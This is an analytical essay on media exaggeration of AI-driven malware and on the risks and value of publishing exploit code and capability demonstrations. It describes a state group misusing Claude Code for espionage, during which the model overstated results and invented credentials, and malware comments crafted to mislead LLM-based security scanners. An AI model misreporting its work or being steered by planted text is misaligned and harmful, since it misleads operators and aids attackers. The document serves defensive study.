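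### Three claims about real attacks

Exaggeration also comes from sources other than prototypes. The boldest recent figure came from *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*, a 2025 working paper from the MIT Sloan School of Management, written with staff of the company Safe Security. The paper examined about 2,800 ransomware incidents and attributed about 80 percent of them to attackers who used AI. MIT Sloan promoted it with an article titled "80% of ransomware attacks now use artificial intelligence".

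The paper's figure means something different from that headline, because the paper's method could count every attack by a gang that used a chatbot only to translate its ransom notes. Readers of the headline could then conclude that AI had played a part in attacks where nobody had looked for it. In October 2025, the security researcher Kevin Beaumont objected that the paper had, without evidence, described almost every major ransomware group as using AI. Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who stopped the WannaCry worm in 2017, criticised the paper too. MIT Sloan then withdrew it, saying it was updating the work in response to recent reviews.

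MIT's name probably helped the figure spread, because many readers would assume that a paper from the university had passed some outside check, though working papers usually haven't. The critics showed that the evidence didn't support 80 percent, but they did not establish the true figure. It could be hard to measure, because AI used to write an email or a program may leave no trace in the attack.

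*GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, Google's November 2025 report, was more careful than much of the coverage. It listed three of its five malware families (FRUITSHELL, PROMPTSTEAL and QUIETVAULT) as seen in operations and the other two (PROMPTFLUX and PromptLock) as experimental. Google wrote that PROMPTFLUX, which used the Gemini model to help rewrite its code, could not yet compromise a victim's device or network. The families also used AI in different ways. FRUITSHELL's AI element, for example, consisted of prompts meant to get past security products that use language models.

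BleepingComputer reported in its headline that Google had warned of "new AI-powered malware families deployed in the wild". The technology site Ars Technica wrote in its headline that the five families "fail to work and are easily detected". Both headlines described all of the malware in terms that fit only some of it, and Google's status column was more informative than either. Google had encouraged the alarming reading by writing of a "new operational phase of AI abuse", a phrase that NYU Tandon repeated.

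The most disputed case involved real victims. In November 2025 Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, about a group it called GTG-1002 and attributed with high confidence to the Chinese state. According to Anthropic, the group used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic said the model did 80 to 90 percent of the work, and people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign.

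Critics quickly asked for technical evidence. Beaumont and a researcher who writes as djnn pointed out that the report had no indicators of compromise, such as the internet addresses or file hashes from an attack. Defenders use these to check whether the same attacker has targeted them too. Others doubted that criminals or spies could get so much useful work from a model that often failed for ordinary users. Anthropic had given some support to that doubt by reporting that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented data, including login details that didn't work.

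Anthropic's public response answered only part of this. Its announcement had said that the attackers made thousands of requests per second. The day after publication, Anthropic corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second. Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence, discussed the human work behind the campaign in an interview with CyberScoop. BleepingComputer reported that Anthropic had not answered its requests for technical information. Anthropic said it had notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities, who could therefore check some claims that the public could not.

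GTG-1002 should not be treated like PromptLock, because Anthropic could see the attackers' requests to its model. Those requests are strong evidence that somebody tried to use the model for espionage, and the company had little obvious reason to invent an embarrassing misuse of its own product. The share of work done by AI is much less certain. A model that sends thousands of requests will dominate any count of actions, even if a person chose the targets and built the system that directed the model. Readers could not tell how much those human contributions mattered.

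Later reports show that a company can publish more without naming its victims. Clark and Baciu both gave timings from the attacks they investigated, so readers could judge the reasons for thinking a model seemed to be involved. Baciu's title describes the school attack as "Part Human, Part Agentic Loop", which is less exciting than a fully automatic attack but fits the evidence. Clark's case reached a wider audience through articles such as Pal's *AI agent reportedly carried out an entire ransomware attack on its own* (2026), where "reportedly" is useful because it marks the claim as someone else's. These later cases make Anthropic's general account more believable, but they don't confirm its percentage.

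### Why the strong version wins

A security company gets attention for finding a threat first, and that attention can help sell its products. Its warning can still be true. These companies also have the analysts and customer data, so a reporter who ignored them would miss most real attacks. But the press seldom gives much space to the second company to announce a threat, so a company that waits to identify who made a strange file may lose the coverage to a competitor.

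Universities want recognition for their staff and a reason for funders to support the next project. A famous prototype may also help a student's career. Raz told CyberScoop that coverage was widespread because PromptLock was presented as being "in the wild", which seems to contradict the health trial's finding that caution doesn't reduce coverage. But one case can't settle the question, and PromptLock would probably have been widely reported anyway because it was new, easy to explain and about AI.

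Newsrooms have to publish quickly, and many rewrite one another's work. TechRadar's PromptLock story and SC Media's *Novel AI-powered ransomware strain examined* both credit The Register. Editors often write the headlines, so a reporter who included a qualification in the story may not have chosen its headline.

There is still a serious argument for vivid coverage, because people who control budgets and laws don't read technical papers, and a warning full of qualifications is easy to put off. Udeshi, one of the NYU researchers, told Washington Square News that the purpose was to alert the community to a new kind of threat. ESET gave a similar reason for announcing a program it thought was only a proof of concept.

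In 1983 President Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames*, a film about a teenager who breaks into a military computer, and asked his advisers whether such a thing could happen. They told him the problem was worse than he thought, and the following year he signed the first presidential directive on computer security. Technical reports on the problem already existed, but they evidently had not had the same effect.

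However, everyone knew that *WarGames* was fiction. In 2007 the Idaho National Laboratory showed that commands sent to a power system could make a large diesel generator shake, smoke and break down. Television stations broadcast the video, which was dramatic without anyone claiming that a foreign power had attacked a real power station. The case for vivid coverage supports showing what a prototype can do as clearly as possible, but not leaving out who built it. A decision-maker who later learns that the "attack" was a university experiment may take the next warning less seriously.

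### Before writing "in the wild"

A reporter can check most of this with a few questions to the company or university that makes the claim:

1. Is there a victim? Ask whether the attacker targeted a real organisation without permission, and whether the attack succeeded. The company may have to keep the name secret, but it can still give the country, the industry and the approximate date. A file on VirusTotal has no victim. An attempt that failed still counts as "in the wild", but the story should say that it failed.

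2. What does the telemetry show? Telemetry is the information that security products send back from customers' computers. Ask how many customers encountered the program and whether any of them were companies or researchers testing it. ESET had seen no sign of PromptLock there, and told reporters so when they asked. A lack of sightings is weaker evidence if the program evaded detection or the company has few customers in the region.

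3. Who made it, and how does anyone know? "Unknown" doesn't mean "criminal". Search for papers and conference talks that describe something similar, under other names too, and follow up any claim of authorship. An unidentified attacker with a real victim is still an attacker in the wild, so attribution matters most when there is no victim. If the story is about AI, ask separately what shows that a model took part.

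4. Has anyone confirmed it independently? Another security company might have its own sightings, or a victim or national cyber agency might confirm the attack. Ten articles based on one company's thread are still one source. An outside expert who has read only the announcement can judge whether the claim is plausible, but can't confirm that it happened.

On 26 August 2025, a reporter asking these questions would have found no victim, no sightings among ESET's customers, no known maker and no independent confirmation. The reporter could still have written a good story that day by stating in the first sentence that ESET had found an AI-directed ransomware program in a public malware collection, that it was probably a proof of concept, and that nobody knew who had made it.

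## What publication does for and to defenders

Even accurate reporting on PromptLock would have left defenders unsure how to respond. Publishing a demonstration is worthwhile if it leads them to prepare for real attacks earlier. It can also help attackers or lead defenders to spend time on the wrong problem. Of these effects, researchers have studied the help to attackers most closely, but nearly all of that work concerns exploits rather than capability demonstrations.

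### Detection work after the demonstrations

Raz and colleagues recorded how their prototype affected a test server's processor, disk and network. The prototype avoided heavy disk activity and the bursts of random numbers by which ransomware is often detected. Its network traffic corresponded to its requests to the language model and stayed below 30 kilobytes per second. Defenders therefore learned mainly which detection methods might fail. The researchers suggested inspecting traffic to language models, but many offices now produce such traffic all day. It would be more suspicious on a server that had never used a model before.

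The Toronto worm left clearer traces. It used unusual ports and stolen passwords, and it added its own login keys to the machines it took over. An attacker could change all of this, but would find it harder to hide the worm's reliance on a language model. Guan and colleagues say that each target took hundreds of requests to the model, and that weaker devices send those requests to infected machines with GPUs. A company might therefore notice its cameras and laptops sending repeated requests to a machine they had never contacted before. This is only an inference from the worm's design and would need to be tested on a busy network.

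Splunk did the most direct detection work, publishing rules based on its tests of a PromptLock sample. It could do this only because a copy had been accidentally uploaded to VirusTotal, so the upload helped some defenders even though it confused others. The rules would probably catch a close copy of PromptLock, but no attack using one is known.

*Prompts as Code & Embedded Keys* describes how SentinelLABS, SentinelOne's research team, planned its search of VirusTotal for prompts and API keys. The team started from known programs, including PromptLock and PROMPTSTEAL, and asked what such programs must contain.

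Almost all of the roughly 7,000 files that contained keys were harmless, so the researchers began with the files that had the most keys, because earlier malware had carried spares in case a company cancelled some. PROMPTSTEAL's samples contained 284 different keys. The search for keys turned up MalTerminal.

PromptLock probably contributed little to that discovery. The NYU team ran open-weight models on its own server, so PromptLock didn't need a commercial key, and the clue about spare keys came from real malware. PromptLock helped more with the search for prompts, because it showed how an author might word a malicious request to look legitimate. That search found many other offensive tools, including assistants for penetration testers, who break into systems with permission. So far, then, the demonstration has mostly helped defenders find other programs whose purpose is uncertain.

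### Do signatures for published code catch real malware?

Defenders can recognize published code if attackers copy it exactly. In *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, Fetterman (2026), of Cisco's research group Talos, traces a trick used in FRUITSHELL, a simple program that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. The file opens with a comment meant to convince language models that it is harmless and needs no analysis. Fetterman links FRUITSHELL to a script in a public GitHub repository. Over 15 months, Talos found the same comment, word for word, in nine other scripts from at least four actors.

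Public code had apparently helped to spread the trick, though the actors might also have copied it from one another. The copying also let Talos find all nine scripts by searching for one piece of text. The trick's benefit to the attackers was modest, because even the best tricks of this kind swayed the analysis in only about 35 percent of test runs. A signature for PromptLock's prompts could likewise catch a criminal who copied them unchanged, though a careful one would reword them.

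A search can also turn up a different kind of malware from the one sought. Researchers at Akamai were looking for malware that uses a language model to write its code. They found a malicious program that disguised its communications as requests to a language model. Antivirus products on VirusTotal had already flagged the file, so the researchers mainly added an explanation of what it was doing.

Exploits offer more evidence because researchers can compare the date of an exploit with that of the first detection rule. *Set an Exploit to Catch an Exploit* (2026) presents a system that turns published exploits into rules for searching a company's logs. Of the 45 vulnerabilities it examines, 37 have a published rule in at least one of three common formats. For 33 of those 37, an exploit was public a median of 22 days before the first rule.

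Either side can cite those 22 days. Attackers could already copy the exploit while most defenders had no public rule, but defenders with a system like this one could have used that time to write their own. Such a system would not cover every exploit, because ordinary logging records activity from only about 60 percent of those in the collection.

Douglas McKee of the security company Rapid7 argues in SC Media's *The case for publishing proof-of-concept code in an AI world* that skilled attackers will write their own exploits whether or not anyone publishes one, and that AI models can now turn a published exploit into detection rules within seconds. But the column opens with React2Shell, a case in which attackers used a public exploit against more than 50 organisations within hours. Companies still have to test and install a detection rule before it protects them, even if a model wrote it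 in seconds.

*NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (2025) similarly argues that when a paper on attacking language software has no usable public code, an attacker may benefit while defenders spend time rebuilding what the paper describes. In its sample of peer-reviewed papers, 36 percent had no such code. The argument is plausible, but the 36 percent measures how often researchers withhold code, not how much harm that does.

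Defenders can also learn from a demonstration that never becomes public. In *Shields up*, Cisco says that working with Mythos Preview and a restricted OpenAI model changed its expectations of attackers and its own defences. Capability demonstrations are meant to produce such changes, but Cisco had early access as a partner, so its example supports vetted access more than open release.

### Does public exploit code increase attacks?

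*Historical Analysis of Exploit Availability Timelines* (Householder, Chrabaszcz and colleagues, 2020) measured how often and how soon exploit code appears. Kenna Security's *Prioritization to Prediction, Volume 7*, which the research company Cyentia produced, examined the attacks that follow, using data on vulnerabilities published up to 2020. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) studied what happened after Anthropic gave large American companies early access to Mythos Preview.

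| Study | Sample | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Householder and colleagues | 75,807 vulnerabilities over six years | Vulnerabilities matched with two public exploit collections | 3,164 had public code, which appeared after a median of 2 days and a mean of 91 |
| Kenna Security | Nearly 60,000 vulnerabilities and 500 organisations | Vulnerabilities with and without public code, and with code before or after the patch | Almost 15 times as much attack activity with code, and attacks 98 days earlier when code came before the patch |
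| Mosk | Vulnerabilities at 13 companies with access and 26 large companies without it | Changes in the two groups after access began | About two-thirds more vulnerabilities with public code, but no clear change in the number exploited |

In Kenna's data, 6.5 percent of vulnerabilities had public code, attackers exploited 3.7 percent, and 1.3 percent were in both groups. Attackers therefore exploited about 20 percent of the vulnerabilities with public code (1.3 divided by 6.5) and about 2.6 percent of those without it (2.4 divided by 93.5).

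The difference is large, but most published exploits still had no known use in an attack, and about two-thirds of the exploited vulnerabilities had no known public code. *My Software has a Vulnerability, should I worry?* (2013) compared a public exploit collection with attacks that the security company Symantec recorded, and concluded that the collection was an unreliable guide to real exploitation.

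Kenna's comparison doesn't prove that the code caused the extra attacks. An easily exploited flaw in popular software will attract both researchers and criminals. Researchers may also write an exploit because attacks have already begun. Kenna says it ruled out the alternative explanations, but it tested only whether early code leads to faster repairs or faster detection. It didn't compare vulnerabilities that were equally attractive to attackers. When it considered only flaws that let an attacker run code remotely, the difference grew to nearly 30 times. That makes the type of flaw a less likely explanation, but it doesn't account for the software's popularity.

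Detection may also explain part of the difference, since sensors detect the attacks they have signatures for, and published code makes a signature easier to write. Kenna found that fewer than 0.2 percent of all detections came on the first day of a signature's use, so new signatures were not simply revealing a large number of attacks already under way. But a vulnerability without a signature could still look unexploited.

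The 98-day figure should also be read with caution, because Kenna Security warns that the number grows with the length of the period it examines. Kenna's *Prioritization to Prediction, Volume 6* had earlier put the shift at 47 days. Organisations took an average of 63 days to fix a vulnerability when exploit code came before the patch, compared with 53 when it came afterwards. This is evidence against the claim that early exploit code makes defenders hurry. However, code that appears before a patch often means that coordination has failed, and that failure could slow the response.

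Calling a vulnerability "exploited" can also overstate how widely it was attacked. The earlier Kenna report followed 473 exploited vulnerabilities from 2019. For three-quarters of them, fewer than one organisation in 11,000 detected attacks. Attacks on only about 6 percent were detected by at least one organisation in 100. The sensors count even attempts against software the target doesn't have.

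Mosk's result looks different because it concerns the total number of exploited vulnerabilities. The companies with access to Mythos Preview disclosed many more flaws, and the number with public exploit code grew roughly in proportion. But the number that attackers exploited within three months of disclosure stayed close to its earlier level, at about 6.5 a month. Mosk suggests that attackers have limited time and choose the most rewarding flaws.

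Published code may lead attackers to choose one flaw over another without greatly increasing the total number they exploit, which would also fit Kenna's finding. The code could still cause harm if it lets more people attack or if the chosen flaw affects more victims. Mosk doesn't measure either effect.

The extra flaws may also have been less useful to attackers, although a standard prediction system rated them about equally dangerous. Mosk acknowledges that the figures can rule out a doubling of attacks but are too imprecise to rule out a moderate change. The study doesn't compare similar flaws with and without published code, so it can't estimate the effect of publishing one exploit.

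Any study of this kind also depends on distinguishing PoCs from attacks. In *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026) found that 40 percent of the exploitation dates in their first measurement were actually the dates when exploit code was published, because a data-collection program had recorded every entry from a public exploit collection as an attack.

Correcting that one mistake reduced the number of vulnerabilities "exploited before disclosure" from 458 to 86. The mistake was similar to calling PromptLock an attack in the wild, but it affected more than 2,000 records. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy found it because their system kept the source of every date. Even after the corrections, most of their exploitation dates were the days a catalogue listed the vulnerability, which can be long after the first attack.

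### Hidden Tear and HexStrike-AI

Hidden Tear, Utku Sen's educational ransomware, is stronger evidence that criminals reuse a complete program when they can. Their versions contained Sen's code, so there is little doubt about their origin. Sen had left weaknesses in the encryption to help victims recover their files. Analysts later built a tool that could decrypt many versions, but a criminal who understood the weaknesses could fix them.

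Sen tried a different safeguard in a second program, EDA2, by leaving a backdoor in the attacker's control panel, which stored the decryption keys. Criminals turned EDA2 into ransomware called Magic. Their free web host then deleted the account and the keys with it, so the safeguard no longer worked.

These cases prove that criminals reused published code, but they can't show how many attacks publication added. Ransomware was already common in 2015, and some of the criminals would have used another program. The cases do show that relying on a deliberate flaw is risky when anyone can edit the code. Leaving a dangerous feature out is safer, although someone may still add it.

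The reports about HexStrike-AI are much weaker evidence. HexStrike-AI is an open-source tool that connects language models to more than 150 security programs, and its developer presented it as a way to test defences. In September 2025 the security company Check Point reported that people on underground forums were discussing how to use it against newly disclosed flaws in Citrix NetScaler, equipment that gives employees remote access to company networks. Some claimed to have succeeded and offered vulnerable systems for sale.

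Forum posts show that would-be attackers were interested in HexStrike-AI, but not that it worked, since sellers exaggerate and buyers can't easily check. Check Point's report did not name a victim or publish technical evidence tying a particular break-in to the tool. When Citrix disclosed the NetScaler flaws, it said attackers were already exploiting the most serious one. Later attacks on NetScaler are therefore weak evidence that HexStrike-AI was used, unless investigators find traces of it.

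### Does it still help to withhold code?

If a model can write an exploit from a patch, withholding the researcher's exploit may gain defenders little time. Silvanovich accepts this reasoning in Project Zero's new disclosure rule. AI systems have improved at the task. In *SEC-bench* (2025), the best agent produced working proofs of concept for 18 percent of the cases.

Mosk describes a US government test from July 2026 in which Mythos Preview achieved 57.2 percent of the attack goals and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 achieved 40.7 percent. The two tests are too different to compare directly, but writing an exploit is becoming less of an obstacle.

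Writing a working exploit is still an obstacle for some flaws and some attackers. Many of the first public exploits for PHP2Shell, the PHP flaws disclosed in October 2026, failed against ordinary servers, even though attackers had the patch and capable models. AI companies also restrict how much their strongest models help with hacking. Withholding an exploit after a patch may therefore delay unskilled attackers by days but do little to slow the best-equipped ones.

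The case for withholding code is stronger for a capability demonstration, because there is no patch for a model to study and an attacker has to start from the published description. In the Toronto project, much of the difficult work was in the software that guided the model, which the team withheld. A good coding model could help an attacker build similar software, but the attacker would still have to test it on a network and fix its mistakes.

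That advantage will shrink as models improve. If a future model can build and test the whole worm from a one-paragraph description, withholding the code will no longer provide much protection. Researchers could test how much protection it provides now by working in an isolated laboratory, giving a current model only the published paper, and measuring how much of the system it can rebuild. They should repeat the test when much better models appear.

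### What defenders fear and what attackers do

In the World Economic Forum's survey of security leaders for its 2025 outlook, 47 percent named attackers' growing abilities as their greatest concern about generative AI. For the 2026 outlook, 29 percent did, while 34 percent named data leaks. The change doesn't suggest that the stories about PromptLock made attackers the main concern of these leaders. But the question covers everything from phishing to malware, so it doesn't measure how much they worried about ransomware directed by a model.

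Defenders also see more alarming numbers. A keynote presentation on Cisco's website, citing a statistics website, says that ransomware acting without human oversight was present in 19 percent of breaches in 2025. Anyone who budgets around that figure will probably expect a very different attacker from the ones investigators usually describe.

SC Media's *Threat actor uses AI-generated malware in network intrusion* (2026) summarises a more typical case, an incident on 3 June 2026 that the security company Huntress investigated. The intruder logged in through Windows Remote Desktop with stolen credentials, then ran an AI-written script to list the network's users, computers and groups. The script had a placeholder where a server's name should have been, unnecessary backup methods and colourful output. The intruder then used legitimate cloud tools to take data out.

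AI made one step of the Huntress attack easier by writing a script from scratch, which a signature for an older script would probably have missed. But a second login check might have stopped the intruder at the start, and a defender could have looked for a user account suddenly listing the whole network. Nothing in the description of the attack suggests that the script contacted a model while it ran, so blocking connections to language models, one of the defences the NYU team suggested, would probably not have stopped it.

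Recorded Future's *AI Malware* similarly says that most activity is AI-assisted coding and early experiments that still depend on people and familiar tools. It also criticises security companies for presenting narrow PoCs as the first AI attacks. Arctic Wolf, another security company, found some AI-written samples that couldn't run, and interprets them as attackers' unfinished attempts.

Cisco Talos' *why metaphor may dictate your security strategy* draws on records of prompts that attackers left on computers. Novices were using AI to assemble faulty malware, while others used it to speed up research into vulnerabilities. These companies all sell security products, and each sees only part of what attackers do, but they have little commercial reason to understate what AI malware can do.

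Autonomous attacks still deserve defenders' attention. Clark's database extortion case and the British school intrusion, where Baciu inferred that a model was helping, both had real victims in 2026. Both are closer to what the NYU and Toronto teams demonstrated than the Huntress case is. Counting past attacks can also underestimate the threat from a new method that is improving quickly.

Attention is misdirected only if it leads to the wrong action. After reading about the Toronto worm, a school might divide its network, replace reused passwords and install patches faster. These steps would also protect it against ordinary intruders, even if an AI worm never attacked it. The headline would do harm if the school instead bought a product that promised to stop "AI ransomware" and left remote desktop open to anyone with a stolen password.

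### False alarms and trust

Security staff already deal with many alerts that turn out to be unimportant. *99% False Positives*, a 2022 USENIX Security paper by Bushra Alahmadi and colleagues, surveyed 20 practitioners in security operations centres and interviewed 21. Participants said many alarms were technically correct but had a harmless explanation in their organisation. An alert about a researcher's prototype could be similar, because the program does encrypt files even when nobody intends an attack. The study is good evidence of analysts' experience, but the 99% in its title is not a measured error rate for the whole industry.

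Repeated false tornado warnings may make people slower to take shelter when a warning is real. In a 2009 study of tornadoes in the United States, Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared areas that had received different proportions of false warnings. They estimated 12 to 29 percent more deaths where the proportion was one standard deviation higher, a fairly typical difference between areas. The comparison can't completely rule out the effects of other differences between the areas.

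Neither study measured the effect of a misreported PoC. People have to act on a tornado warning within minutes, and it often comes from the same weather service as the last one. But PromptLock was a single story that reached defenders through many companies and newspapers, most of which mentioned that it was probably a prototype, so it may have had no lasting effect on trust.

Researchers could test this by showing security staff either a labeled or an unlabeled report of the same prototype. They could ask what the staff would do that day, then send a correction and later a warning about a real attack. The experiment should record useful precautions as well as wasted hours, because an alarming report could increase both.

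### A simple model of the costs and benefits

These effects can be put into one formula:

*V* = *n* × *p* × *s* − *q* × *D* − *n* × *m* × *c*

The terms are:

- ***V*:** the net value of the release to everyone except attackers, in dollars.
- ***n*:** the number of organisations that hear about it.
- ***p*:** the share of them that take a useful precaution earlier because of it.
- ***s*:** the average amount each of those organisations saves by acting earlier, after paying for the precaution.
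- ***q*:** the probability that the release leads to a series of attacks that would not otherwise have happened.
- ***D*:** the damage those attacks would do.
- ***m*:** the share of organisations that waste effort because they misunderstand the release.
- ***c*:** the average cost of that wasted effort.

The first part of the formula is the value of earlier preparation, the second is the help to attackers, and the third is the cost of misdirected effort. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 10,000 organisations hear about the release, a useful precaution saves $5,000, a wasted investigation costs $1,000, and the additional attacks would do $10 million of damage.

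| Release | *p* | *q* | *m* | Preparation | Help to attackers | Misdirected effort | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled, with code | 2% | 5% | 2% | $1,000,000 | $500,000 | $200,000 | +$300,000 |
| Unlabeled, with code | 2% | 5% | 10% | $1,000,000 | $500,000 | $1,000,000 | −$500,000 |
| Labeled, without code | 1.8% | 1% | 2% | $900,000 | $100,000 | $200,000 | +$600,000 |

The first two releases contain the same code, so they help attackers equally. The label improves the result by $800,000 because fewer organisations waste effort. The unlabeled release might frighten more defenders into useful action, but *p* would have to rise from 2 to 3.6 percent just to match the labeled release.

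The decision about the code depends on different assumptions. The labeled release with code would lose all its net value if *q* rose from 5 to 8 percent. If the damage were $100 million instead of $10 million, this would happen at a *q* of only 0.8 percent. Withholding the code remains the better choice in this example unless defenders need it so much that withholding it reduces the share of organisations that prepare from 2 percent to below 1.2 percent.

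The formula leaves out any loss of trust in future warnings, which would count against the unlabeled release. It also adds up gains and losses that fall on different people. A bank may use the code to improve its defences while a small clinic is attacked with it, and a positive total doesn't make that fair to the clinic.

The case for a label depends mainly on whether it prevents more wasted effort than useful preparation. An experiment with security staff could measure that fairly cheaply. The case for releasing code depends most on *q* and *D*, neither of which the exploit studies can supply for a capability demonstration. Hidden Tear shows that releasing ready-to-use code carries a real risk, but a researcher deciding whether to release the next AI worm would still have to guess how large the risk is.
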